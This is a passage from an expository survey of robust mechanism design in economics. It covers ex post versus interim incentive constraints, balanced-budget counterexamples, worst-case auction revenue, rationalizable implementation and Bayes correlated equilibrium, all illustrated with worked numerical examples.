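Adding these gives q₂ ≥ q₁, so the buyer with the higher value must win at least as often. In an earlier version of the paper, Morris and Bergemann (2004) show more generally that when people value money in the same way and payments are unrestricted, the designer can extract everyone's beliefs, and the only remaining constraints are between types with the same beliefs and different payoff types.

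If the decision must work on every type space, all the ex post constraints apply again. In the small type space from the proof, person i is certain of θ₋ᵢ, and some payments must make honesty optimal for that person. The designer uses those payments for person i when the others report θ₋ᵢ, then does the same for every other θ₋ᵢ and every other person. Together, these payments make honesty an ex post equilibrium.

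This works because the designer can set each person's payments without regard to anyone else's. Bergemann and Morris call an environment separable if the outcome has one common part and a private part for each person, and each person cares only about the common part and their own private part. In a separable environment, the designer's goal fixes the common part for each profile of payoff types, and the designer may choose each private part separately from a set of acceptable ones. A social choice function is a special case, with only one acceptable choice for each private part. The equivalence holds in every separable environment.

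### When payments have to balance

If the payments must add up to zero, what one person receives has to come from the others, so the environment isn't separable. Bergemann and Morris showed that the equivalence can then fail. The following example, with invented numbers, has three people. An agency assigns a plot of land to Ana, who is a wheat grower, a rice grower or a mixed farmer, and wants each kind of farmer to get the matching plot. Ben knows whether the spring will be dry or wet, and Carla knows the same about the summer. Neither of them cares which plot Ana gets. Ana's payoff from the matching plot is 0, and her payoffs from the other plots are:

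| | Both seasons dry | One dry, one wet | Both seasons wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixed farmer on the wheat plot** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Mixed farmer on the rice plot** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Wheat or rice grower on the mixed plot** | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Wheat grower on the rice plot, or rice grower on the wheat plot** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The agency can achieve its goal on every type space by offering a choice of bets to anyone who claims to be a mixed farmer. The "dry" bet pays Ana 1 if both seasons are dry and costs her 1 if both are wet. The "wet" bet reverses these payments. Carla pays or collects half of the bet according to Ben's report, and Ben pays or collects the other half according to Carla's, so neither can gain by misreporting.

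A mixed farmer can always do as well with the dry bet as on the wheat plot, and with the wet bet as on the rice plot, so she has no reason to lie, whatever she believes about the weather. A wheat or rice grower who claimed to be a mixed farmer would never gain, and would lose 2 if the bet turned out wrong. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium for any beliefs.

But Ana's choice of bet depends on her beliefs, and an ex post mechanism can use only payoff types. Ben and Carla don't care about the plot, so neither one's payment can depend on their own report, or they would pick the report that paid more. With Ana's report fixed, her payment is therefore the sum of a part that depends on Ben's report and a part that depends on Carla's. So her payments for "both dry" and "both wet" must have the same total as her payments for the two cases with different seasons.

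Let D be the extra amount that Ana receives as a mixed farmer compared with a wheat grower. If both seasons are dry, D must be at least 1, or a mixed farmer would ask for the wheat plot. If both are wet, a mixed farmer must receive at least 1 more than a rice grower, and a rice grower can receive at most 1 less than a wheat grower, so D must be at least 0. If the seasons differ, D can't be above 0, or a wheat grower would ask for the mixed plot. The values of D in the first two cases therefore add up to at least 1, and those in the two cases with different seasons add up to at most 0. These totals have to be equal, so no ex post mechanism with balanced payments exists.

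The bets are a legitimate use of beliefs because the agency doesn't need to know what Ana believes. It lets her choose, and she gets the right plot either way. If the agency insisted on ex post incentives, it would have to give up a goal that it could achieve on every type space.

### If only common priors count

Some economists accept that the designer doesn't know the participants' beliefs, but think those beliefs should come from a common prior. The theorem for social choice functions still holds under this restriction. The small type space in the proof already has a common prior, under which person i's payoff type is random and everyone else's is fixed. The interim constraints on all type spaces with a common prior therefore imply the ex post constraints.

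The designer can use the side bets if they know that the common prior is the correlated one in the first example. But a designer who has to allow for every common prior must also allow for independent types, whose beliefs reveal nothing.

If every combination of payoff types must have positive probability, nobody can be certain of θ₋ᵢ, so the argument needs one more step. Suppose that person i would gain 0.1 by lying at some θ₋ᵢ and would never lose more than 1 by lying elsewhere. Under a prior that gives that θ₋ᵢ a probability of 0.95, person i still gains at least 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.045 on average by lying. A mechanism that violates an ex post constraint therefore also violates an interim constraint under some prior that gives every combination positive probability.

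Money complicates this, because a designer who can choose new payments for each prior could make them larger as θ₋ᵢ becomes more certain. The cost of a lie elsewhere would then have no upper limit. In a supplement to the 2005 paper, Bergemann and Morris give conditions under which the equivalence extends to priors of this kind when people care about money as well as the decision. One condition limits how much it can matter which decision is made, and they give an example to show that this condition is hard to drop.

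## Stronger and weaker tests of mechanisms, 2006 to 2026

The 2005 theorem shows that a rule works on every type space only if reporting one's type truthfully is an ex post equilibrium. Economists have since proposed stricter and weaker tests, partly because almost no rule passes the ex post test in some settings.

### Settings where only constant rules pass

In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) considered people who each know several things, whose payoffs depend on what the others know, and who can pay or receive money. They proved that for almost all such payoff functions, the only deterministic rules that satisfy the ex post constraints are constant, meaning that they choose the same outcome whatever people report.

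In an example with invented numbers, Ann and Bob must decide whether to build a bridge that costs 8. Ann has seen a traffic survey with score t and a soil survey with score s. The bridge is worth t + s to her and 2t to Bob, so they should build it if the total, 3t + s, is above 8. They should build if t is 3 and s is 1, which gives a total of 10, but not if t is 1 and s is 3, which gives 6.

But the bridge is worth 4 to Ann in both cases. With Bob's report fixed, she in effect chooses between building at one price and not building at another. If building costs her less than 4 extra, she wants the bridge in both cases, and if it costs more, in neither. At exactly 4 she is indifferent and might do as the designer wishes. But she would then also ask for the bridge with scores of 1.1 and 3.3, when it is worth only 4.4 + 2.2 = 6.6 in total.

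The designer could give up on efficiency and let the decision depend on Ann's scores only through t + s. But if Bob has private information too, the same reasoning applies to him. Wherever the decision is about to change, both must be indifferent at the prices they face. If t falls slightly and s rises just enough to keep Ann indifferent, Bob must stay indifferent too. His price can depend on Ann's report, but the same price change has to work for everything Bob might know at such a point. If his own information affects how much he cares about traffic, one price change usually can't do this. Jehiel and colleagues express the requirement by saying that certain "rates of information substitution" must be equal across people, which leads to differential equations that typical payoff functions don't satisfy.

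The result doesn't apply to private values, or to the two collectors in the last section, who each had a single appraisal. Bikhchandani replied in a paper first circulated as *The Limits of Ex Post Implementation Revisited*. He showed that useful rules can pass in sales of private goods, even if each bidder has several pieces of private information. A losing bidder usually doesn't care who wins, whereas a bridge affects everybody, so the designer of a sale has fewer conditions to satisfy. Bergemann and Morris (2009) point out in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* that an efficient rule also always passes if people have identical interests, because nobody gains by misleading the others.

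In *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (2007), Jehiel and his coauthors use a weaker test, which requires each strategy to be optimal given only the information that the mechanism releases. If the mechanism announces only the decision and the payments, Ann must be content with her report after hearing them, but not necessarily after learning everything Bob knows. The paper gives an example of a useful mechanism that meets this test.

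### Worst-case revenue

A seller might earn more from a rule that fails the ex post test, even if many rules pass it. A seller who doesn't know the buyers' beliefs could ask about them and then offer suitable side bets. Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, asked whether this would help. Their seller estimates how the buyers' values are distributed but knows nothing about their beliefs, and judges each auction by its lowest expected revenue over all possible beliefs.

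Li (2017), in *Essays on Mechanism Design*, describes two possible justifications for using a dominant-strategy auction. The auction has a maxmin foundation if no other auction has higher worst-case revenue. It has a Bayesian foundation if no other auction earns more under some assumption about buyers' beliefs. A Bayesian foundation implies a maxmin foundation, because the dominant-strategy auction earns the same whatever the buyers believe, and any other auction earns no more under that assumption.

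The two buyers from the last section illustrate this. Each values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and their values are the same with probability 0.8. The second-price auction earned 1.4 on average and the side-bet auction earned 1.6. The best dominant-strategy auction differs from the second-price auction in one price. A buyer who reports 2 when the other reports 1 pays 1.5 instead of 1. An honest buyer with value 2 gains 0.5 in that case. Reporting 1 instead would give the buyer a one-half chance of getting the item at a price of 1, for the same expected gain of 0.5. Average revenue rises to 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.5.

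Now suppose that buyers with value 2 still think the other's value is 2 with probability 0.8, but buyers with value 1 think the other's value is equally likely to be 1 or 2. A buyer with value 1 then expects to break even on a bet that pays x if the other reports 1 and costs x if the other reports 2, so the seller can attach this bet to a report of 1. A buyer with value 2 who lied would expect to lose 0.8x − 0.2x = 0.6x, so the seller can charge honest buyers with value 2 an extra 0.6x. But the seller still estimates that a buyer with value 1 faces another buyer with value 1 80% of the time, and so expects to lose 0.6x on each bet. Half the buyers have each value, so the extra charges and the losses cancel. Linear programming confirms that no mechanism earns more than 1.5 with these beliefs, so the dominant-strategy auction has a Bayesian foundation here.

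Chung and Ely proved that both foundations exist if the distribution of values is regular. The condition concerns a buyer's virtual value, which is the buyer's value minus an allowance for rent. If the seller sells to a buyer with value 1, buyers with value 2 can imitate that buyer, so the seller has to leave them more rent. In the example, the virtual value of a buyer with value 1 is

1 − 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.75 if the other's value is 1, and

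1 − 0.8 / 0.2 = −3 if the other's value is 2.

A buyer with value 2 has a virtual value of 2, because 2 is the highest possible value and so no higher-value buyer could imitate them. The seller wants to give the item to the buyer with the highest virtual value, if it is positive. Regularity essentially means that a buyer who wins under this plan would still win with a higher value if the others' values stayed the same. Without regularity, some buyers would gain by understating their values, and the seller couldn't carry out the plan.

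Li's thesis, in a chapter written with Yi-Chun Chen, extends the result to public goods and to trade between a fixed buyer and a fixed seller. The main requirement is that each type's most tempting lie doesn't depend on what the others report. In an auction, for example, a buyer is always most tempted to report the next lower value. The requirement fails for two shareholders who may each end up buying or selling. A shareholder with a moderate value wants to understate it when buying and overstate it when selling, and whether he buys or sells depends on the other's value. For a trading problem of this kind, Chen and Li constructed a single mechanism that, whatever the traders believe, earns strictly more than the best dominant-strategy mechanism.

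Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, apply the same idea to ignorance of things other than beliefs. Their designer has a prior for some parts of people's private information but not for others, and doesn't care directly about the parts without a prior. A knowledge-based mechanism uses only the parts covered by the prior. For example, a firm may have good data on what each division needs but not know how its manager weighs one division against another. With a knowledge-based mechanism, the firm bases the budget on each division's own needs and doesn't try to find out the manager's priorities.

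Zhang and Zhou give two conditions under which such a mechanism is best in the worst case. First, types that differ only in the unknown part must have the same most tempting lie. Second, the set of their possible payoffs must be convex, so that one worst-case type can represent them all. In the auction example, the worst-case type with value 1 has the 50:50 belief. If the types' most tempting lies differ, as the shareholders' do, the designer can sometimes gain by telling the types apart.

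Tilman Börgers criticized Chung and Ely's argument because its worst-case criterion ignores how a mechanism performs in all other cases. As Börgers, Li and Wang (2024) recount in *Undominated Mechanisms*, he showed in 2017 that every dominant-strategy mechanism in this setting is dominated, meaning that some other mechanism does at least as well for all beliefs and better for some. The better mechanism uses side bets between people whose beliefs have no common prior. With three bidders, for instance, the seller could run the usual auction and also offer, for a fee, to arrange a bet between the first two on what the third will report. If they disagree strongly enough, both accept and the seller earns the fee. Otherwise revenue stays the same. The objection is weaker if the seller is confident that the bidders have a common prior, because no such bet would then attract both.

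In another example from Börgers and his coauthors, the seller knows that each of two values is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 but not how they are correlated. Among standard dominant-strategy auctions, the highest worst-case revenue comes from a second-price auction with a random minimum price, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.75. If both values are 0.3, this auction sells the item with probability 0.4 and earns 0.12 on average, while a modified auction sells it with probability 0.8 and earns 0.24. The modified auction never earns less than the original, and honesty is still a dominant strategy, but the two are equally good by the worst-case criterion.

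### When honesty is not the only equilibrium

The tests so far require only that honesty be an equilibrium, even if the participants might prefer another one. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, shows that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the designer assumes that participants will play whichever equilibrium the designer likes best.

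Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, study an example that Rafael Repullo devised in 1985. An employer has a delicate task and a routine one for two workers, who are each either a beginner or an expert. The employer wants to pay experts more, give the delicate task to an expert if only one worker is an expert, and split both tasks if the workers are equally skilled. If the employer simply asks the workers about their skill, their payoffs are:

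| | The other reports "beginner" | The other reports "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| **Beginner, honest** | 2 | 4 |
| **Beginner, claims to be an expert** | 2 | 4 |
| **Expert, honest** | 2 | 4 |
| **Expert, claims to be a beginner** | 1 | 0 |

Honesty is a dominant strategy for every worker. But a beginner loses nothing by lying, so there is also an equilibrium in which all workers say they are experts. Two beginners then get 4 each instead of 2, and an expert working with a beginner also gets 4 instead of 2.

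A more elaborate mechanism can't remove this equilibrium. If a mechanism has an ex post equilibrium with the outcomes the employer wants, some message gets a worker treated as an expert. If all workers send that message, the result is the same as if they had all claimed to be experts, and a beginner again has nothing to gain by switching.

Brown and his coauthors tested whether people's dislike of lying would help. They ran 14 sessions with 159 people at Texas A&M University. A third player represented the employer and earned less for each worker the mechanism misclassified, so lies hurt somebody. Some workers chose between neutral labels such as "Option A", while others had to type a statement such as "I am a beginner". In half the versions, workers could also decline to answer. A beginner who lied then lost 2 if the other worker declined, so lying was no longer a dominant strategy, but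 everyone claiming to be an expert was still an equilibrium.

When workers had to type an explicit lie to misreport, they reported more honestly and the designer's payoff rose. Changing the mechanism so that lying was no longer a dominant strategy had a smaller effect. The explicit-lie design relaxes the usual assumption that people care only about their own material payoffs. But participants earned $13.61 on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would behave with a salary at stake.

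### Requiring the right outcome in every equilibrium

Bergemann and Morris's 2009 paper sets a stricter test than their 2005 theorem, requiring every equilibrium on every type space to give the right outcome. A designer can check this without constructing type spaces. The designer deletes messages round by round, as in interim correlated rationalizability, but allows each payoff type any belief about the others' payoff types and remaining messages. The mechanism passes if all surviving messages lead to the right outcome.

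Suppose that n buyers have payoff types between 0 and 1, and that the item is worth

θᵢ + γ × (the sum of the others' types)

to buyer i. The number γ measures how much buyers care about one another's information. The buyer with the highest report wins and pays the second-highest report plus γ times the sum of the others' reports. The collectors' auction was of this kind, with n = 2 and γ = 0.5.

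Honesty is an ex post equilibrium, but some lies cost nothing because they don't change who wins. The seller therefore occasionally replaces the auction with a lottery, in which a buyer who reports r gets the item with probability r/n. The payment is such that buyer i's payoff, multiplied by n, is

r × (θᵢ + γ Σθⱼ) − r²/2 − γ r Σrⱼ,

where θⱼ and rⱼ are the others' types and reports. This is largest at

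r = θᵢ + γ Σ(θⱼ − rⱼ).

The same report is optimal in the auction. If the other bidders are honest, the sum is zero and honesty is the only best response, whatever γ is. If they understate their types by 0.5 in total and γ is 0.3, a bidder's best response is to overstate his or her own type by 0.15.

With three buyers, the others can misstate their types by at most 2 in total. If γ is 0.3, a best response is therefore never more than 0.6 from the truth. Once everyone knows this, the others' misstatements total at most 1.2, so a best response is within 0.36 of the truth. Each round multiplies the limit by γ(n − 1) = 0.6. If γ is 0.6, each round would multiply it by 1.2, so the process never rules anything out:

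| Rounds of deletion | Largest possible misstatement, γ = 0.3 | Largest possible misstatement, γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 0.6 | 1 |
| **2** | 0.36 | 1 |
| **3** | 0.216 | 1 |
| **10** | 0.006 | 1 |

With γ = 0.3, only the truth survives. With γ = 0.6, there is a type space with a very bad equilibrium. Suppose that a buyer of type θ is certain that both others have type

0.5 + (0.5 − θ) / 1.2.

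A buyer of type 0 thinks the others have type 0.92, and a buyer of type 1 thinks they have type 0.08. Both conclude that the item is worth 1.1, and so does every type in between. If the others always report 0.5, a buyer's best response is also to report 0.5, whatever their type. So everyone reports 0.5, and the auction awards the item at random. With γ = 0.3, a buyer of type 0 would value the item as much as the other types do only if they thought the others had type 1.33, which is impossible.

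Bergemann and Morris proved that more complicated mechanisms don't help. If every change of type should affect the outcome in some case, a mechanism can pass the stricter test only under two conditions. Honesty must be strictly better than any lie when the others are honest, and people must not depend too much on one another's information. In the linear case, the second condition is that γ(n − 1) is below 1, or more generally that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of dependencies is below 1. Chung and Ely (2019), in a paper written by 2001, had reached the same limit for single-item auctions. The second condition always holds with private values, because γ is then zero. If people have identical interests, γ is 1, so no mechanism can pass the stricter test even with two people, although passing the ex post test is automatic.

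The beliefs in the bad equilibrium do not come from a common prior. A buyer of type 0 is certain that the others have type 0.92, but a buyer of type 0.92 is certain that they have type 0.15. Bergemann and Morris examined the role of the common prior in a separate 2008 paper. Their example can be described as a group choosing the size of a park, where an acre is worth θᵢ + γΣθⱼ to person i. The best report follows the same formula as in the lottery, but uses the expected values of the others' types and reports instead of the actual ones.

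Let eᵢ be person i's misstatement, rᵢ − θᵢ. In equilibrium, as long as the limits of 0 and 1 don't bind, eᵢ is −γ times the total misstatement that i expects from the others. Multiplying both sides by eᵢ, averaging under the common prior and adding over all people gives

(1 − γ) × E(Σeᵢ²) = −γ × E((Σeᵢ)²).

If γ is between 0 and 1, the left side can't be negative and the right side can't be positive. Both must be zero, so everyone is honest with probability 1. So γ = 0.6 is harmless in the park example if the designer is sure that people have a common prior.

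### Using what people know about each other

*Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) also requires every equilibrium to give the right outcome, but it allows people to know the values of their neighbors in a network as well as their own. The designer wants to give a good to the person who values it most, without using money. The recipient gets the good's full value, and everyone else gets a fraction α of the recipient's value. If α is 0.5, someone who values the good at 0.4 would rather it went to a person with value 0.9, which gives them 0.45, but not to a person with value 0.7, which gives them 0.35.

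Makihara proved that a mechanism can pass the test exactly when at least two people are neighbors of everyone else. The designer can then compare these two people's reports and withhold part of the good if they disagree. The amount withheld is just large enough that the one with the lower value still concedes and the other has no reason to dispute the truth. Other people cause difficulties because they may not care what they report. Someone who thinks the good will go to the best candidate anyway loses nothing by making a false report about a neighbor.

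If the designer can also rule out weakly dominated messages, one person connected to everyone is enough. This condition is more realistic, since an organization is more likely to have one such supervisor than two. The ordinary ex post test requires only that nobody is isolated, so the stronger conditions come from allowing for all possible beliefs. If the designer instead wants to maximize the sum of everyone's payoffs, everyone must know everyone else's values.

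A network that fails the test may contain a smaller group with two members who know everyone in it. The designer can then find the best candidate in that group. If the group includes four of six people, only the two outside it can have higher values than the winner.

### Types near a single model

A designer may be fairly confident about one type space and worry only about small errors in it. In *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, Chung and Ely (2002) studied a designer who wants every equilibrium to produce the desired outcome but allows for the slightest doubt about payoffs. They found that this requirement substantially reduces the range of rules a mechanism can implement.

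Marion Oury and Olivier Tercieux proposed a seemingly weaker test in *Continuous Implementation* (2012). The mechanism must have an equilibrium that gives the desired outcomes in the designer's type space and nearly the same outcomes for types whose beliefs are similar up to some order.

This requires much more than a single good equilibrium. If sending messages may involve tiny costs, a mechanism with finitely many messages passes only if every rationalizable message in the original type space leads to the right outcome. Otherwise, as in the structure theorem, some nearby type has a wrong message as its only rationalizable choice. In the example of the two workers, honesty and lying pay the same if both know that they are beginners, so an extra cost of one cent for an honest report is enough to make both lie.

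The test is still weaker than Bergemann and Morris's, because it considers only messages that are rationalizable given the beliefs in one type space. The designer doesn't have to allow for the strange beliefs that led all three buyers to report 0.5, unless the original model contains them.

### Partial knowledge of beliefs

In 2017 Mariann Ollár and Antonio Penta studied designers who know some facts about people's beliefs but not all. Makihara describes their main tool, a "moment condition", which is a fact about the average of the others' types that all admissible beliefs share. The designer uses it to adjust payments so that people have less reason to respond to one another's lies.

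The park example shows how this can work. With three people and γ = 0.6, the original payment includes a charge of 0.6 × r × (the sum of the others' reports). Because of this charge, a person's best report depends on whether the others lie. Now suppose everyone expects the others' types to average 0.5, whatever their own type is, so that the expected sum is 1. The designer can replace the charge with 0.6 × r. The best report becomes

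r = θᵢ + 0.6 × (expected sum of the others' types − 1) = θᵢ,

whatever the others report. Honesty is now the only rationalizable choice, although γ(n − 1) is above 1.

The designer needs to know only one average here, and beliefs can otherwise be anything. A small mistake about that average has only a limited effect. For example, someone who expected the others' types to average 0.6 would overstate their own by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. In the original mechanism, by contrast, unusual beliefs could lead people of every type to send the same report.

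Another approach limits how far participants have to reason. In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, Börgers and Jiangtao Li consider mechanisms in which people need beliefs about others' preferences but not about others' beliefs. Suppose a seller names a price and a buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer compares the price with the item's value, so the seller needs only to estimate that value. Harsanyi's regress therefore stops at the first step, although the seller has no dominant strategy, because the best price depends on the estimate. Börgers and Li show that such mechanisms can be more flexible than dominant-strategy ones in voting and in trade between two people.

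### When only the distribution of payoffs is known

In some markets, an economist can estimate how payoffs are distributed but not what the participants know. Records may show what oil fields turned out to be worth, for example, but not what each bidder learned from its own surveys. There are infinitely many possible information structures, so the economist can't analyze each one separately. Bergemann and Morris introduced Bayes correlated equilibrium to cover them all at once.

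A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a joint probability distribution p over the state ω and everyone's actions. It must satisfy two conditions. First, the probabilities of the states must match the known prior. Second, suppose a mediator draws a state and a set of actions from p and privately tells each player only their own action. Each player must then be willing to follow the recommendation. For every player i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′, this requires

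Σ p(ω, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ; ω) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ; ω)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the states and the others' actions a₋ᵢ. These conditions are linear in p, so a computer can check them or search for the best and worst cases.

No real mediator is necessary, because the Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can occur under some information structure with a common prior. In any Bayesian equilibrium under such a structure, each player's action is optimal given their signal, so it is also optimal on average over all signals that lead to that action. The distribution of states and actions therefore satisfies the conditions. Conversely, if a distribution p satisfies them, the recommendations can serve as the players' signals, and following them is a Bayesian equilibrium. If the economist knows that players have at least certain information, the recommendations can be added to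 it.

In *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures* (2017), Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Morris used this method to find the lowest revenue that a first-price auction can produce. In such an auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose two bidders both value the item at v, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If both know v, they both bid v and the seller earns ½ on average. If each knows only this distribution, they both bid ½ and the seller again earns ½. Revenue can fall to 1/6 if the bidders have other information about v.

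The limit comes from a simple deviation. Suppose a bidder replaces every bid below some amount b with b. This matters only when the winning bid w is below b. A bidder who would have lost then gains v − b, while one who would have won pays b − w more. In equilibrium this change can't benefit either bidder. Adding their gains and losses shows that when w is below b,

the average of v + w is at most 2b.

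This inequality holds for every b and every information structure. Revenue is lowest when the two sides are equal for every b in the range of winning bids, which happens if the winning bid is always v/3. The winning bid is then below b when v is below 3b, and in those cases v averages 1.5b and w averages 0.5b. Average revenue is a third of the average value, or 1/6.

This outcome arises when each bidder's signal is the square of a separate random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the item's value is the higher of the two signals. In equilibrium, each bidder bids a third of their own signal. The bidder with the higher signal wins, so the winning bid is a third of the value. Bidding less would lower a bidder's expected profit, and bidding more, up to 1/3, would leave it unchanged.

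A seller who fears such information may prefer different rules. In *Optimal Auction Design with Common Values*, Brooks and Du (2021) let the seller choose any mechanism while an imaginary opponent, called Nature, chooses the bidders' information to minimize the seller's profit. They found a mechanism and an information structure that are optimal against each other, whichever equilibrium the bidders play. In their proportional auction, each bidder submits one number as a bid. The sum of the bids determines the probability that the item is sold and the total the bidders pay, and each bidder's chance of winning is proportional to their bid. If the bids are 3 and 1, the first bidder is three times as likely to get the item as the second.

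The proportional auction protects the seller whatever information the bidders have, but Brooks and Du assume that the seller and the bidders all know the true distribution of values. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover bidders who are wrong about that distribution or who have different priors.
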